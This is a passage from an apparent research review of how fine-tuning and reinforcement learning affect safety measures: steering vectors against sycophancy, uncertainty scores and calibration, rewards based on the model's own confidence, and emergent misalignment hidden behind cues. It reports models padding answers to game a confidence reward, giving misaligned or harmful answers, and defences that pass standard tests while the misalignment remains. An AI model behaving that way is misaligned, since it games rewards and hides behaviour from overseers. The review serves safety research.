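For the training test, they fine-tuned each model on 1,000 sycophantic answers mixed with 1,000 ordinary instruction examples. They added the vector wherever the model was predicting part of an answer, and removed it before testing. After ordinary fine-tuning, the 35B model gave sycophantic answers to 345 of 400 test prompts. After fine-tuning with the vector at a strength of +5, it gave them to 131, a reduction of 53.5 percentage points. Modest negative strengths increased learned sycophancy in all three models.

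Because the comparison is with ordinary fine-tuning, these results don't show that the vector makes a model less sycophantic than it was before fine-tuning.

### How compensation could reverse the sign

Wang and colleagues attribute the reversal to the weights compensating for the vector. Fine-tuning changes the weights more when the model gives the training answer a low probability. Suppose the model gives the next word of a sycophantic answer a probability of 50%, a shortfall of 0.5. If adding the vector raises the probability to 88%, the shortfall is only 0.12, so training changes the weights less. If subtracting the vector lowers the probability to 12%, the shortfall is 0.88, so training changes them more. When the developer removes the vector, only the changes to the weights remain.

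They also give a simplified formula for where training ends up. Let a₀ be the model's initial push towards sycophancy, a† the push that the training data call for, and β the push that the vector supplies. If w measures how strongly training fits the data and ρ measures resistance to change, then

push learned by the weights = [w × (a† − β) + ρ × a₀] / (w + ρ)

With invented values of a₀ = 0, a† = 10, w = 3 and ρ = 1, the results are:

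| Vector during training | Total push during training | Push after removing the vector |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7.5 | 7.5 |
| +4 | 8.5 | 4.5 |
| −4 | 6.5 | 10.5 |

Adding the +4 vector to the original model at inference would instead raise its push from 0 to 4, because the weights can't adjust.

The experiment supports this account because reversing the vector reversed the effect, even though the training answers were the same for both signs. But Wang and colleagues describe compensation as a prediction about behaviour, which minimising the loss does not guarantee. They also say the experiment doesn't establish that the weights acquire an exact negative copy of the vector.

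### Random directions and stronger vectors

Any large disturbance during training might reduce sycophancy, so Wang and colleagues also trained each model with three random features from the autoencoder. For each feature, they subtracted the sycophancy rate after positive injection from the rate after negative injection, and averaged the difference over strengths of 1, 2 and 5. A large positive average means that models were much less sycophantic after positive injection than after negative injection, as predicted.

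| Model | Sycophancy feature | Random features |
|---|---|---|
| 2B | 36.8 points | −5.8 to 1.2 |
| 9B | 6.5 points | −1.1 to 0.8 |
| 35B | 41.0 points | −14.5 to 15.0 |

The chosen feature had the clearest effect in every model, though the effect in the 9B model was small. At higher strengths, random features could reduce sycophancy in the 35B model at least as much as the chosen one. A reduction at those strengths is therefore poor evidence that the vector worked through sycophancy.

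Strong vectors also damaged the answers. Wang and colleagues saw no obvious repetition or degradation at strengths from −10 to 10 in the 2B model, −200 to 150 in the 9B model and −30 to 15 in the 35B model. Outside these ranges, a lower sycophancy rate may only mean that the answers got worse, because repetitive and unclear answers count as not sycophantic.

Grant and colleagues also found that the vector's direction mattered when they trained a small Qwen model on malicious answers. The malice vector lowered the trait score from about 92 out of 100 to 33, while a random vector of the same length left 98% of the learned malice in place.

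However, their results complicate the idea that the vector works by making the training answers easier to predict. The vector made them easier to predict only at strengths up to about 1. At a strength of 2 it made them harder to predict but protected the model better, and at 9 the trait score was below 3. The simplified formula allows for this. If the vector supplies a push of 24 when fitting the data requires 10, the model overshoots by 14 and initially fits the data worse than it would with no vector. Training then moves the weights in the opposite direction until their own contribution is −10.5.

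Grant and colleagues observed such a change in the training signal. Data that pushed activations towards malice without the vector pushed them the other way when it was present. When the researchers removed this part of the signal, the trait score rose from 24 to 43, still far below the score of 90 without protection. Something else must also contribute to the protection.

The same measurement can be used as a quick check before training. It correctly predicted that a malice vector would protect against sycophancy but a sycophancy vector would not protect against malice. It isn't fully reliable, because the hallucination vector changed the signal strongly but gave little protection.

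The effect also occurs without a fixed vector. In *Inoculation Adapters*, Riché, Tan and colleagues (2026) supplied the unwanted trait through a small set of extra weights, which they removed after training. Across nine experiments, both this method and preventative steering suppressed unwanted traits on average, but when suppression was stronger, models often learned the desired traits less well.

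Using the opposite sign to strengthen a desirable trait has worked less well. In *Anatomy of Post-Training*, Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026) tried to make models learn more refusal by steering on the preferred answers during preference training. This was less effective than changing the reward directly, and it weakened the refusal vector's effect at inference. A vector recalculated from the trained model was also weaker, but the drop was smaller. Steering on the rejected answers worked better and preserved more of the vector's effect. A developer who plans to use a steering vector after training therefore has to test it again on the trained model.

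Some developers build steering permanently into the weights, but the model's behaviour still needs retesting after further fine-tuning. *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?* (2026) reports that fine-tuning can restore the old behaviour even when the edit to the weights remains.

### Sycophancy as a proxy for refusal

Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026) found in *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* that sycophancy vectors point away from the direction associated with refusal, and that steering towards sycophancy generally makes models more compliant with harmful requests. This gave reason to expect that a less sycophantic model would refuse more of these requests, but the evidence is about steering at inference, not training. If eagerness to please causes both flattery and harmful compliance, training could reduce the flattery without changing the compliance.

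Wang and colleagues tested refusal on 296 clearly harmful requests, with the vector removed. In the 35B model, sycophancy fell by 62%, as described earlier, while refusals rose only from 237 to 242 (2.1%). In the 2B model, the same strength of +5 reduced sycophancy by 43 percentage points, but refusals also fell by 7.1 points and harmful answers became more common. Negative vectors raised sycophancy substantially in all three models, but refusals stayed the same in the 9B model, rose slightly in the 35B model and fell modestly in the 2B model.

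The result also depended on steering strength. At +10 instead of +5, the 2B model refused 224 of the requests, compared with 124 after ordinary fine-tuning. A developer who tested only +5 and one who tested only +10 would have drawn opposite conclusions about whether reducing sycophancy improves refusal in this model.

Refusal improved more consistently when the user put pressure on the model. Wang and colleagues added a short appeal to each request, such as praise or an expression of trust, and urged the model to comply. The table gives the share of requests refused with and without this pressure. The positive vectors had strengths of +10, +80 and +30, so the models in the table are not the ones that produced the 62% and 2.1% figures.

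| Model and training | Refused without pressure | Refused under pressure |
|---|---|---|
| 2B, before fine-tuning | 41.9% | 65.2% |
| 2B, ordinary fine-tuning | 41.9% | 57.4% |
| 2B, with positive vector | 75.7% | 75.0% |
| 9B, before fine-tuning | 87.2% | 90.9% |
| 9B, ordinary fine-tuning | 78.4% | 65.5% |
| 9B, with positive vector | 76.7% | 80.1% |
| 35B, before fine-tuning | 88.9% | 91.9% |
| 35B, ordinary fine-tuning | 80.4% | 64.2% |
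| 35B, with positive vector | 85.8% | 90.5% |

In the 35B model, training with the vector recovered about 95% of the refusals under pressure that ordinary fine-tuning had lost. In the 9B model, it recovered more than half, even though refusals without pressure fell slightly. Part of the improvement came from greater resistance to pressure: among requests that both versions of a model refused without pressure, training with the vector reduced harmful answers under pressure by 12 to 23 percentage points.

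It is less clear that lower sycophancy caused this recovery. The pressure test did not include models trained with random features, and in the 35B model such features could reduce sycophancy just as much at high strengths. The strength of +30 is also above the range where that model's answers showed no obvious degradation, although only 2% of its answers on the sycophancy test were repetitive or unclear. The effect of the pressure is also hard to interpret, because all three original models refused more often with the appeal than without it. Perhaps the appeal not to refuse made the requests look more suspicious.

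Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, found a similarly weak link in two Qwen2.5 models and a Llama model. Preventative steering reduced sycophancy in all three, but the safety benchmarks gave conflicting results about whether the models had become safer. In Llama, where sycophancy fell most, the rate of harmful answers rose from 8.2% to 11.9% on HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, but fell from 8.5% to about 6.5% on the unsafe prompts in XSTest. In the larger Qwen model, the HarmBench rate was unchanged at 48%, while the XSTest rate rose from 42% to 59%. Each result comes from a single training run, so the smaller differences may be noise.

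The hallucination vector had a much larger effect on safety, even though it targeted a trait with no obvious connection to refusal. As Tang and colleagues increased its strength from 0 to 3, harmful answers on HarmBench fell from 61% to 22% in Llama and from over 70% to under 7% in both Qwen models. Hallucination scores stayed at 70% or above, so a developer who watched only the targeted trait would have missed most of the change. But fine-tuning on the hallucination data seems to have weakened refusal, and the vector may largely have counteracted that damage.

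## Uncertainty scores after different kinds of training

Uncertainty scores let a developer look for likely errors without reading a model's activations or labelling any answers. Most depend on the model's own probabilities, which training changes, so the same score can become better at detecting errors after one kind of training and worse after another.

### From token probabilities to stated confidence

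A language model gives every possible next token a probability. Multiplying the probabilities of the tokens in an answer gives its *sequence probability*:

P(answer) = p₁ × p₂ × … × p_L

Here L is the number of tokens. Long answers have low sequence probabilities even when the model is fairly sure of every word. Perplexity adjusts for this:

perplexity = P(answer)^(−1/L)

Suppose one answer has two tokens, with probabilities 0.9 and 0.5, and another has eight tokens, each with probability 0.9. Their sequence probabilities are almost equal, at 0.45 and 0.43. But their perplexities are 1.49 and 1.11, so perplexity indicates much higher confidence in the longer answer.

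*Token entropy* also takes account of the words the model could have used instead. At each position it is

H = −Σ p(v) × log p(v)

summed over every token v in the vocabulary, and researchers usually average it over the whole answer. It is zero when a single token has all the probability. It can be high even when the model knows the answer, for instance if the model might start with either "Paris" or "The".

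Semantic entropy applies the same formula to clusters of sampled answers that share a meaning:

semantic entropy = −Σ p(C) × log p(C)

where p(C) is the share of samples in cluster C. Some versions weight each sample by its probability. A developer can also just ask the model how confident it is. This *stated confidence* is part of the model's text, so it need not agree with the probabilities.

To measure calibration, researchers sort answers into groups by confidence and compare each group's average confidence with its accuracy. The *expected calibration error* (ECE) is

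ECE = Σ (share of answers in the group) × |accuracy − average confidence|

A low ECE doesn't mean that a score can pick out the wrong answers. In this invented example, training makes a model more accurate and also makes it equally confident about everything:

| | Confidence when right | Confidence when wrong | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.90 | 0.80 | 50% | 0.45 | 1 |
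| After training | 0.95 | 0.95 | 80% | 0.15 | 0.5 |

The calibration error falls by two thirds after training, mostly because the model makes fewer mistakes. But although a threshold of 0.85 would have caught every wrong answer before training, no threshold is useful for catching the remaining ones.

### Fine-tuning on factual questions

In *Small Updates, Big Doubts*, Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested seven uncertainty scores on three models with 3 to 7 billion parameters. They fine-tuned each model on three sets of factual questions, using three methods that train a small number of added weights. Accuracy rose by 0.1 to 6.1 percentage points. The AUROC for detecting wrong answers rose by up to 0.14, but the gains varied between uncertainty scores.

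The table shows some of the results for a Llama model on TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions. SelfCheckGPT counts how many sampled answers support the main one. The middle column shows the average result for the three methods, and the last column shows the result of fine-tuning all of the model's weights.

| Score | AUROC before | After training added weights | After training all weights |
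|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.815 | 0.864 | 0.887 |
| SelfCheckGPT | 0.859 | 0.877 | 0.883 |
| Sequence probability | 0.815 | 0.880 | 0.882 |
| Perplexity | 0.833 | 0.860 | 0.837 |
| Mean token entropy | 0.846 | 0.826 | 0.811 |

With the added weights, AUROC rose by 0.0646 for sequence probability and fell by 0.0197 for mean token entropy. A developer comparing the two on the original model would have picked token entropy, which was the worse one after fine-tuning. But token entropy improved for all three models on SQuAD, where the model is given a passage containing the answer, and for the Mistral model on every question set.

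Detection may have improved much more than accuracy because fine-tuning made the format of answers more uniform. Hu and colleagues found that the gains came with less variation in answer length, which they use as a sign of uniformity. In a hypothetical example, a model is certain that the answer to one question is Paris, but divides its probability equally among four wordings, so each has a sequence probability of 0.25. On another question, it gives a wrong name 40% of the time, always as a single word, so the wrong answer looks more certain than the right one. If fine-tuning teaches the model to use one wording, the sequence probability of "Paris" rises to 1 and the right answer now ranks above the wrong one, although the model has learned no new facts.

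The researchers tested whether short answers alone could explain the gains by putting examples of short answers in the original Llama model's prompt. On the two question sets without a passage, answer lengths did not become more uniform and the detectors did not improve. On TriviaQA, for example, the average AUROC of the three scores based on repeated samples fell from 0.845 to 0.833. On SQuAD, which includes a passage, the prompt made lengths more uniform, and the AUROC of semantic entropy rose from 0.715 to 0.767. The detectors improved where lengths became more uniform. However, this control covers only one model and three question sets, and it doesn't explain why token entropy sometimes got worse.

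New linear probes fitted to the fine-tuned models detected wrong answers better on TriviaQA, worse on NQ-Open, and sometimes better and sometimes worse on SQuAD. Because of these mixed results, Hu and colleagues decline to describe the gains as better calibration or greater awareness of uncertainty. The study shows a mild decoupling, since a large improvement in a detector is a poor guide to how much more accurate the model has become. No score was inverted, as every AUROC was still above 0.6.

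*Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection* trains models to vary their answers, which looks like the opposite approach. For about 12% of a Llama model's wrong answers on SQuAD, all ten samples were identical. Identical samples have zero semantic entropy, so the detector treats these answers as certain. The remedy was fine-tuning on several wordings of each correct answer, using DPO to favour varied sets of answers over repetitive ones, or both.

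Across three models and three question sets, the average AUROC of semantic entropy was 0.712 before training, 0.736 after ordinary fine-tuning and 0.761 after both diversity methods. About half of the improvement came from ordinary fine-tuning. There were exceptions, such as a Mistral model on SQuAD, whose AUROC fell from 0.708 to 0.698 after DPO for diversity.

This result is compatible with the benefit of a uniform format, because semantic entropy ignores differences in wording and the extra variety changed the answers' meaning mainly when the model was wrong. The training made the proxy more informative, so it caused neither decoupling nor inversion. But it also changed how much entropy to expect from a wrong answer, so an alarm threshold set on the original model would need rechecking.

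### Why right-or-wrong rewards lead to overconfidence

Reinforcement learning on maths and code usually gives a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for an incorrect one. Suppose that a model can't tell apart two kinds of question. The answer is A for 60% of them and B for the rest. If the model answers A with probability p, its average reward is

0.6 × p + 0.4 × (1 − p) = 0.4 + 0.2 × p

This is highest when p is 1. Training therefore pushes the model to answer A every time, with a sequence probability of 1, although it will be right only 60% of the time. Supervised fine-tuning on the correct answers minimises a different quantity:

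−0.6 × log p − 0.4 × log(1 − p)

This is lowest when p is 0.6, which matches the model's real chance of being right.

*Know When You're Wrong* (2026) makes the same distinction between training methods and tests it with an uncertainty score. The score is based on the probabilities of a few key tokens, such as "Yes" and "No" when the model judges its own answer. On a Qwen model with 4 billion parameters, supervised fine-tuning raised the score's average AUROC from 0.806 to 0.879 and cut its calibration error from 0.163 to 0.034. GRPO and DPO made the score less reliable, although someone who had validated it only on models with supervised fine-tuning would have expected them to make it more reliable.

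Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026) give a more general argument in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*. For any question, the expected reward is the total probability the model gives to correct answers, so a model can reach the maximum by putting all its probability on one of them. They state that every optimal model does this unless the training objective includes an entropy term, which rewards the model for spreading its probability. That is too strong, because a model that divides all its probability among several correct answers earns just as much. Their proof shows only that a model with all its probability on one correct answer is among the best.

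A model's certainty becomes a problem when it carries over to new questions, though certainty about a correct answer is fine. Ma and colleagues point out that a small change to a question can change the correct answer while barely changing the model's probabilities.

### Calibration before and after GRPO

They tested this by training Qwen3-8B with GRPO on maths problems. On one set of competition problems, the model's average confidence rose from about 0.88 to more than 0.98. These are the averages over five maths benchmarks:

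| Source of confidence | Training | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | None | 49.0% | 0.311 | 0.796 |
| Token probabilities | GRPO | 60.4% | 0.248 | 0.749 |
| Stated confidence | None | 46.4% | 0.435 | 0.609 |
| Stated confidence | GRPO | 57.4% | 0.372 | 0.532 |

As in the invented example, the calibration error fell while the scores became worse at finding wrong answers. This is an effect inversion if a developer uses calibration error as a proxy for how well confidence identifies mistakes. For token probabilities, the inversion may be smaller than it looks, because the five separate AUROCs before training average 0.776, not the reported 0.796, and the AUROC rose on one benchmark.

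Stated confidence ended up almost unrelated to correctness. On MATH-500, a set of 500 problems, its AUROC was 0.475, slightly below the 0.5 expected from random ranking. But the model got only about 12% of these problems wrong, and with so few errors, a difference this small could easily be chance.

Ma and colleagues also measured calibration error only for groups of answers whose confidence exceeded their accuracy. This measure of overconfidence rose from 0.312 to 0.362 for token probabilities but fell from 0.426 to 0.363 for stated confidence. Under the paper's formula, it could never exceed the overall ECE, but the reported values often do. The calculation probably averages over the overconfident answers alone. If so, the increase for token probabilities could mean that fewer answers were overconfident, but that those answers were more overconfident than before.

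In a separate GRPO run on programming problems, however, the AUROC rose on all three coding benchmarks, in one case from 0.659 to 0.788, although the measure of overconfidence also increased on all three. Right-or-wrong rewards therefore don't always make confidence less useful for ranking answers, even when they make it too high.

### Training confidence separately

One way to improve calibration is to reward the model for it. *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (2026) describes a method called RLCR, in which the model gives an answer and a confidence q, and the reward depends on both. The penalty is the squared difference between q and the result, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If an answer has a 60% chance of being right, the average penalty is 0.24 for a confidence of 0.6 and 0.40 for a confidence of 1, so the model gets more reward on average by reporting its uncertainty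 accurately.

In experiments by Ma and colleagues, RLCR reduced the average ECE on maths to 0.139, but accuracy was 56.5%, lower than with GRPO. They blame a conflict between training for accuracy and training for calibration. When a model is overconfident, training can lower its average confidence by making its most confident answers rarer, but those answers are also more often right, so accuracy falls.

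Decoupled Calibration Policy Optimization (DCPO) gives the reasoning and the stated confidence separate rewards, and each reward changes only the probabilities of its own tokens. The target for the confidence combines whether this answer was right with the share of right answers among eight attempts at the same question. With DCPO, accuracy was 60.8% and the ECE was 0.128. Without this separation, accuracy fell to 57.3% and the ECE rose to 0.258. DCPO also made stated confidence much better at ranking right answers above wrong ones. On the 2024 AIME, its AUROC was 0.914, compared with 0.556 after GRPO, but the AIME set has only 30 competition problems, so the exact figures are uncertain.

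*Know When You're Wrong* recommends repairing uncertainty scores after reinforcement learning with a further round of supervised fine-tuning on the model's own outputs. *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) introduces another repair, CREDO, which measures a model's confidence by the relative probability of two reserved tokens and trains it directly to match correctness. The paper reports that accuracy and calibration improved together on both maths and code. All of these methods require knowing which training answers are right.

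### Confidence as the reward

If confidence correlates with correctness, a developer might try rewarding a model for confidence alone, without checking its answers against correct ones. *Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning* (Prabhudesai, Chen and colleagues, 2025) used the negative of the mean token entropy as the only reward. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model improved from 76.2% to 82.3% on MATH-500 and from 11.0% to 27.0% on the AIME problems. Rewarding correct formatting instead raised the scores to only 77.4% and 15.6%, so better formatting doesn't explain the whole gain.

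These tests favoured the method because the models mostly trained on the same questions they were tested on, though without seeing the answers. The exception was GSM8K, a set of school maths problems with separate training questions. There, confidence beat the format reward by 49.2% to 39.3% for a Mistral model, but the difference was at most a percentage point for the other five models.

Longer training on more questions undoes the gains. In *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, He, Zuo and colleagues (2026) trained a small Qwen model on about 17,000 maths problems, rewarding each answer that agreed with the majority of the model's samples. At first this worked as well as training on the correct answers, but then accuracy fell while the reward kept rising. Even with the most stable settings they found, the model collapsed after about 1,000 updates.

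The effect actually reverses as training continues. Someone who stopped training early would have concluded that confidence was a good substitute for correct answers.

The mathematics is simple for majority voting. If the majority answer has probability p, the ideal update with a KL penalty of strength β gives it a new probability of

p × e^(1/β) / (p × e^(1/β) + 1 − p)

With β = 1, an answer that starts at 60% rises to 80% after one such update and 92% after two. Real updates are smaller but go in the same direction. He et al. prove that the probability approaches 100% as long as the majority answer stays the same and each update makes it more likely. The formula has no term for whether the answer is correct, so training strengthens a wrong majority answer just as much as a right one. In a related experiment, they rewarded low entropy on 25 problems, training on one at a time. The model's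 most likely answer switched between correct and incorrect on only three of them.

How the model collapses depends on which score is rewarded. Rewarding sequence probability led to very short answers, because every extra token lowers the sequence's probability. Rewarding low entropy led to repetition, because repeated text is easy to predict and lowers the average entropy. Training with majority voting or a score called *self-certainty* led to slower deterioration.

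### Self-certainty as a loss and as a relative weight

Self-certainty measures how far the model's predictions are from treating every token as equally likely. At each position, with V tokens in the vocabulary, it is

−(1/V) × Σ log(V × p(v))

and the score for an answer is the average over its tokens. Zhao, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason without External Rewards*, used it as the reward for GRPO in a method called Intuitor. After training on 7,500 maths problems, a Qwen model with 3 billion parameters scored 61.2% on MATH-500, up from 54.4%. Ordinary GRPO with correct answers reached 63.6%.

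Training with self-certainty directly as a loss raised accuracy at first, but accuracy then collapsed, while Intuitor remained stable. As with attached and detached probe scores, the direct version lets training raise the score by changing the probabilities used to compute it, whereas Intuitor uses the score only to decide which sampled answers to favour. With Intuitor, the model can still learn to write text that scores well.

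Zhao and colleagues calculated self-certainty with a frozen copy of the original model. After about 100 updates, the model being trained had learned to pad its answers in a way that raised the score, and its accuracy collapsed. The problem did not appear when the score came from the current version of the model. A frozen copy had worked well as a source of rewards in the harmfulness experiments, so neither arrangement is safer in general.

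Intuitor's stability may also depend on the length of training. Most of its runs made only one or two passes through the problems, and He and colleagues found that self-certainty also deteriorated gradually over longer runs. The larger Qwen models also collapsed at first when trained with Intuitor, and needed a simpler prompt, a lower learning rate and more samples per question.

Within those limits, self-certainty distinguished right from wrong answers on MATH-500 after Intuitor training, and did so better than after GRPO, although the model had become more confident overall. Neither decoupling nor inversion occurred in these runs, but the score was effectively inverted by the end of the runs with the direct loss and those with the frozen scorer.

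### When confidence is a useful training signal

Rewarding confidence works best when the model's confident answers are already mostly right. He et al. suggest checking this by training a model on majority votes and recording how soon it collapses. Across seven models, the ones that collapsed later gained more from ordinary reinforcement learning with correct answers. The check needed no correct answers and less than a fifth as much generated text as the full training runs.

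Training on a small set of questions is also safer. Training on 32 or 128 questions did not cause a collapse within 600 updates, but training on 512 or more did. With 32 questions, the model stayed closer to its starting point, which may have protected its general abilities. Small sets suit developers who are adapting a model to a few particular questions, as Prabhudesai and colleagues mostly did.

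Training on majority answers can improve a model even when most of those answers are wrong. He and colleagues chose 32 problems on which almost every initial majority vote was wrong. Training made the model more certain of these wrong answers, but its accuracy on other maths tests improved. Confidence can therefore be a poor guide to correctness on the training questions even when it is a good guide elsewhere, and a falling error rate on a separate test doesn't show that the reward was accurate during training.

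Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* that a reward becomes easier to exploit as it relies less on independent evidence. Running a program or checking a sum provides such evidence, because the result doesn't depend on how sure the model is.

### Calibration after sycophantic rewards

Rewarding a model for agreeing with users might also damage its calibration, since the reward does not depend on whether the user is right. Sahoo (2026) tested this on Qwen3-8B in *Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning*. In GRPO training, the model received +1 for agreeing with a planted wrong answer, −1 for contradicting it and +0.2 for hedging, with a bonus of up to 0.5 for confident language. Sahoo also trained a control model with supervised fine-tuning on correct answers to trivia questions.

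On 1,000 multiple-choice questions, the expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.097 for the original model, 0.099 for the control and 0.103 after the sycophantic rewards. These differences are small enough to be chance (p = 0.38 against the original model and 0.41 against the control), although the paper's title implies an effect. Sahoo describes the effect as directional but not statistically significant, and suggests that the model resisted the training. Before training, the model corrected the planted answer in two of three sampled prompts.

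Sahoo then recalibrated all three models by fitting a correction to their probabilities on 200 of the questions. On the other 800, the ECE after recalibration was 0.042 for the sycophantic model (down from 0.107), 0.037 for the control and 0.060 for the original model, which had no fine-tuning. Sahoo treats the gap between 0.042 and 0.037 as damage that recalibration can't repair, but the sycophantic model still ended up better calibrated than the original.

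The experiment therefore shows neither decoupling nor inversion. If the rewards did make the model much more sycophantic, the nearly unchanged ECE would be a case of decoupling, because a developer monitoring calibration would have missed the change. To establish this, researchers would need to measure sycophancy and calibration in the same trained model, including on questions where the user suggests a wrong answer.

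## Behavioural tests after different kinds of mitigation

Two models given different mitigations can get the same score on a behavioural test for different reasons. One may have lost a bad tendency, while the other still has it but doesn't show it on the test prompts.

### Emergent misalignment

Much of the evidence comes from studies of *emergent misalignment*, in which fine-tuning a model on a narrow kind of bad behaviour makes it behave badly on unrelated subjects. Jan Betley and colleagues discovered it in 2025 after fine-tuning GPT-4o to write insecure code without warning the user. The model then praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code.

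In the standard test, a model answers eight open questions, such as how to make a quick buck, and another language model grades the answers. *ContextLift* (Mai and Kaczér, 2026), for example, counts an answer as misaligned if it scores below 30 out of 100 for alignment and at least 50 for coherence.

Before any mitigation, the fine-tuned GPT-4o gave misaligned answers 20% of the time on ordinary questions and 65% of the time when the prompts resembled its coding tasks. Dubiński and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning shifted the model's behaviour in general and also taught it to behave badly when a prompt shares features with the training data. A mitigation can undo the general shift, which is all the standard test measures, without undoing the second effect.

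### Test results with and without a cue

They checked this for several mitigations by asking the standard questions with and without a cue that resembled the training data. The cues were sea-related wording for the fish recipes, a code-like answer format for the insecure code, a note about preparing a class for the educational requests, and the training instruction itself for inoculation prompting.

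| Mitigation | Model | Misaligned without cue | Misaligned with cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixing poisonous fish recipes with four times as many harmless recipes | GPT-4o | 0% | 1.4% to 8.7% on three questions |
| Mixing insecure code with four times as much ordinary chat | GPT-4.1 | Below 2.1% | 31.2% |
| Fine-tuning on 10,000 good answers after the insecure code | GPT-4o | Near 0% | 0.41% |
| Giving an educational reason for each insecure code request | GPT-4.1 | Near 0% | 7.1% |
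| Inoculation prompting against a Hitler persona | GPT-4.1 | 6% | 13% |

The gap varies widely. The 0.41% after later fine-tuning amounts to about ten answers out of 2,400, mostly to two of the eight questions, so this mitigation nearly worked. The educational framing left a clear problem in GPT-4.1 but almost none in GPT-4o, where the rate with the cue was 0.3%. General tests didn't expose the problem either. The GPT-4o model trained on fish recipes did as well as the original on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions.

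How much the cued rate matters depends on where people use the model. If a share f of conversations contain a cue, and the misalignment rates are c with the cue and u without it, then

overall rate = f × c + (1 − f) × u

For the GPT-4o model trained on 90% insecure code, c was 25% and u was close to zero. If 1% of a product's conversations contained the cue, about 0.25% of its answers would be misaligned. In a coding product where 60% of conversations contained the cue, 15% of answers would be misaligned. The standard test estimates only u, so it would give the same result for both products.

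*Inoculation prompting* works rather like preventative steering. During training, the developer adds an instruction that asks for the unwanted behaviour or makes it acceptable, and removes the instruction afterwards. The Hitler experiment trained GPT-4.1 on 90 answers that fitted Hitler's biography, mixed with about 3,000 harmless examples. When a question used the same answer format as the 90 answers, the model gave its name as Hitler 31% of the time. Training with the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character" reduced that rate almost to zero in most runs.

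Restoring the instruction raised the rate to nearly 100%. Some models also claimed to be Hitler after the instruction "When roleplaying, be funny!" or even "Never adopt any unexpected characters". This comes close to an effect inversion, since the mitigation improved the standard result but seems to have made the behaviour more common under certain instructions. However, the 31% comes from a test without any instruction, and instructions also changed the rate unpredictably in models trained without inoculation. A different inoculation prompt suppressed the persona in every run, and only instructions very close to that prompt brought the persona back.

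Misalignment also depended on how the training answers were produced. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on wrong answers to trivia questions, using an inoculation prompt. With the prompt restored, 21.6% of its answers to the standard questions were misaligned if another model had written the training answers, compared with 11.6% if GPT-4.1 had written them itself. For DeepSeek-V3.1, the rate fell from 18.4% to 3.1% when the training answers included written reasoning. It fell to 6.3% when the researchers generated the answers with reasoning and then deleted the reasoning, so the reasoning text accounts for only part of the improvement.

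These details may explain why inoculation has looked better in practice. Anthropic researchers reported in 2025 that it reduced emergent misalignment by 75% to 90% in reinforcement learning, where the model reasons before answering and writes its own answers. But they ran their tests without the training prompt. They also found that ordinary safety training eliminated misalignment on chat-like tests but left up to 70% of it on some tests where the model acted as an agent.

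### Why a defence can pass the standard test

Mai and Kaczér explain the hidden misalignment as a spurious correlation, like the one between bird type and background in the Waterbirds dataset. If every medical prompt in the training data has a bad answer and every other prompt has a good one, a medical context is enough to predict a bad answer. Adding good answers on other subjects doesn't weaken that link.

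They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on bad security, legal or medical advice and tried two kinds of added safety data. The first consisted of ordinary requests with good answers. In the second, which they call ContextLift, half of the examples repeated the other half, with the same good answers but one sentence added to each request. The added sentence came from the fine-tuning data and described a user's situation. In the test, the cue was a single sentence of this kind before an unrelated question. The table gives the range across the three subjects.

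| Safety data added | Misaligned without cue | Misaligned with cue |
|---|---|---|
| None | 34.4% to 37.7% | 63.4% to 75.3% |
| Ordinary safety examples | 1.9% to 5.6% | 18.9% to 58.2% |
| ContextLift | 1.2% to 6.0% | 2.6% to 12.8% |

On the medical data, a developer using only the standard test would have slightly preferred the worse defence. Without a cue, the rate of misaligned answers was 5.6% with ordinary safety examples and 6.0% with ContextLift. With a cue, the rates were 58.2% and 12.8%. Copying the safety examples without the extra sentence didn't help. Sentences from everyday chats, unrelated to the bad advice, provided about three quarters of the benefit, so the method can still help a developer who doesn't know which training data are bad.

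ContextLift has a narrow aim, and the models still gave bad advice in more than 92% of their answers when users asked for advice on the subject of the fine-tuning. The experiment also covers only one model. The cues came from the same subjects as the added sentences, so the experiment doesn't show how well the defence works against other kinds of cues.

A developer who knows what the bad data looked like can at least test for likely cues. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (Kwon, Mammeri and colleagues, 2026) compares two ways of finding them. After inoculation, Qwen2.5-7B gave misaligned answers 1.2% of the time with no instruction and 48.1% of the time with the training instruction restored. Kwon and colleagues tried many other instructions and measured how similar each was to the training instruction, both in wording and in the activations it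 produced. Similarity in activations predicted the misalignment rate better, with a rank correlation of 0.89 compared with 0.67 for wording. On a 14-billion-parameter model, the correlations were 0.77 and 0.51.

The difference was larger for a harmless habit, writing in capital letters. Similarity in activations correlated with the habit's return at 0.90 and 0.92, while similarity in wording had weak negative correlations. Searching for instructions that sound like the training prompt can therefore miss ones that bring the behaviour back. The result is only a correlation, though, and it covers two behaviours in one family of models. *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026) takes the most direct approach, testing each inoculated model both with no instruction and with the training instruction restored. It also trains models to answer the same way in both cases.

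Surface features of the data can also make a mitigation look better than it is. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) describes misaligned models that seemed to recover after only a few good examples. Much of this recovery depended on differences in response length. Once the researchers equalised the lengths, they could again make the models misaligned and realign them repeatedly. They conclude that emergent misalignment is more brittle than earlier work implied, so the exact rates in all these experiments may depend on details of the training data.

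*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) argues that a developer who claims to have fixed misalignment should show that the tendency is gone, not just suppressed. In the paper's experiment, a defended model became misaligned again when the prompt resembled an inoculation instruction. Asking the model more questions is therefore not enough, because the developer has to find out how easily the tendency comes back.

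### Equal refusals, unequal robustness

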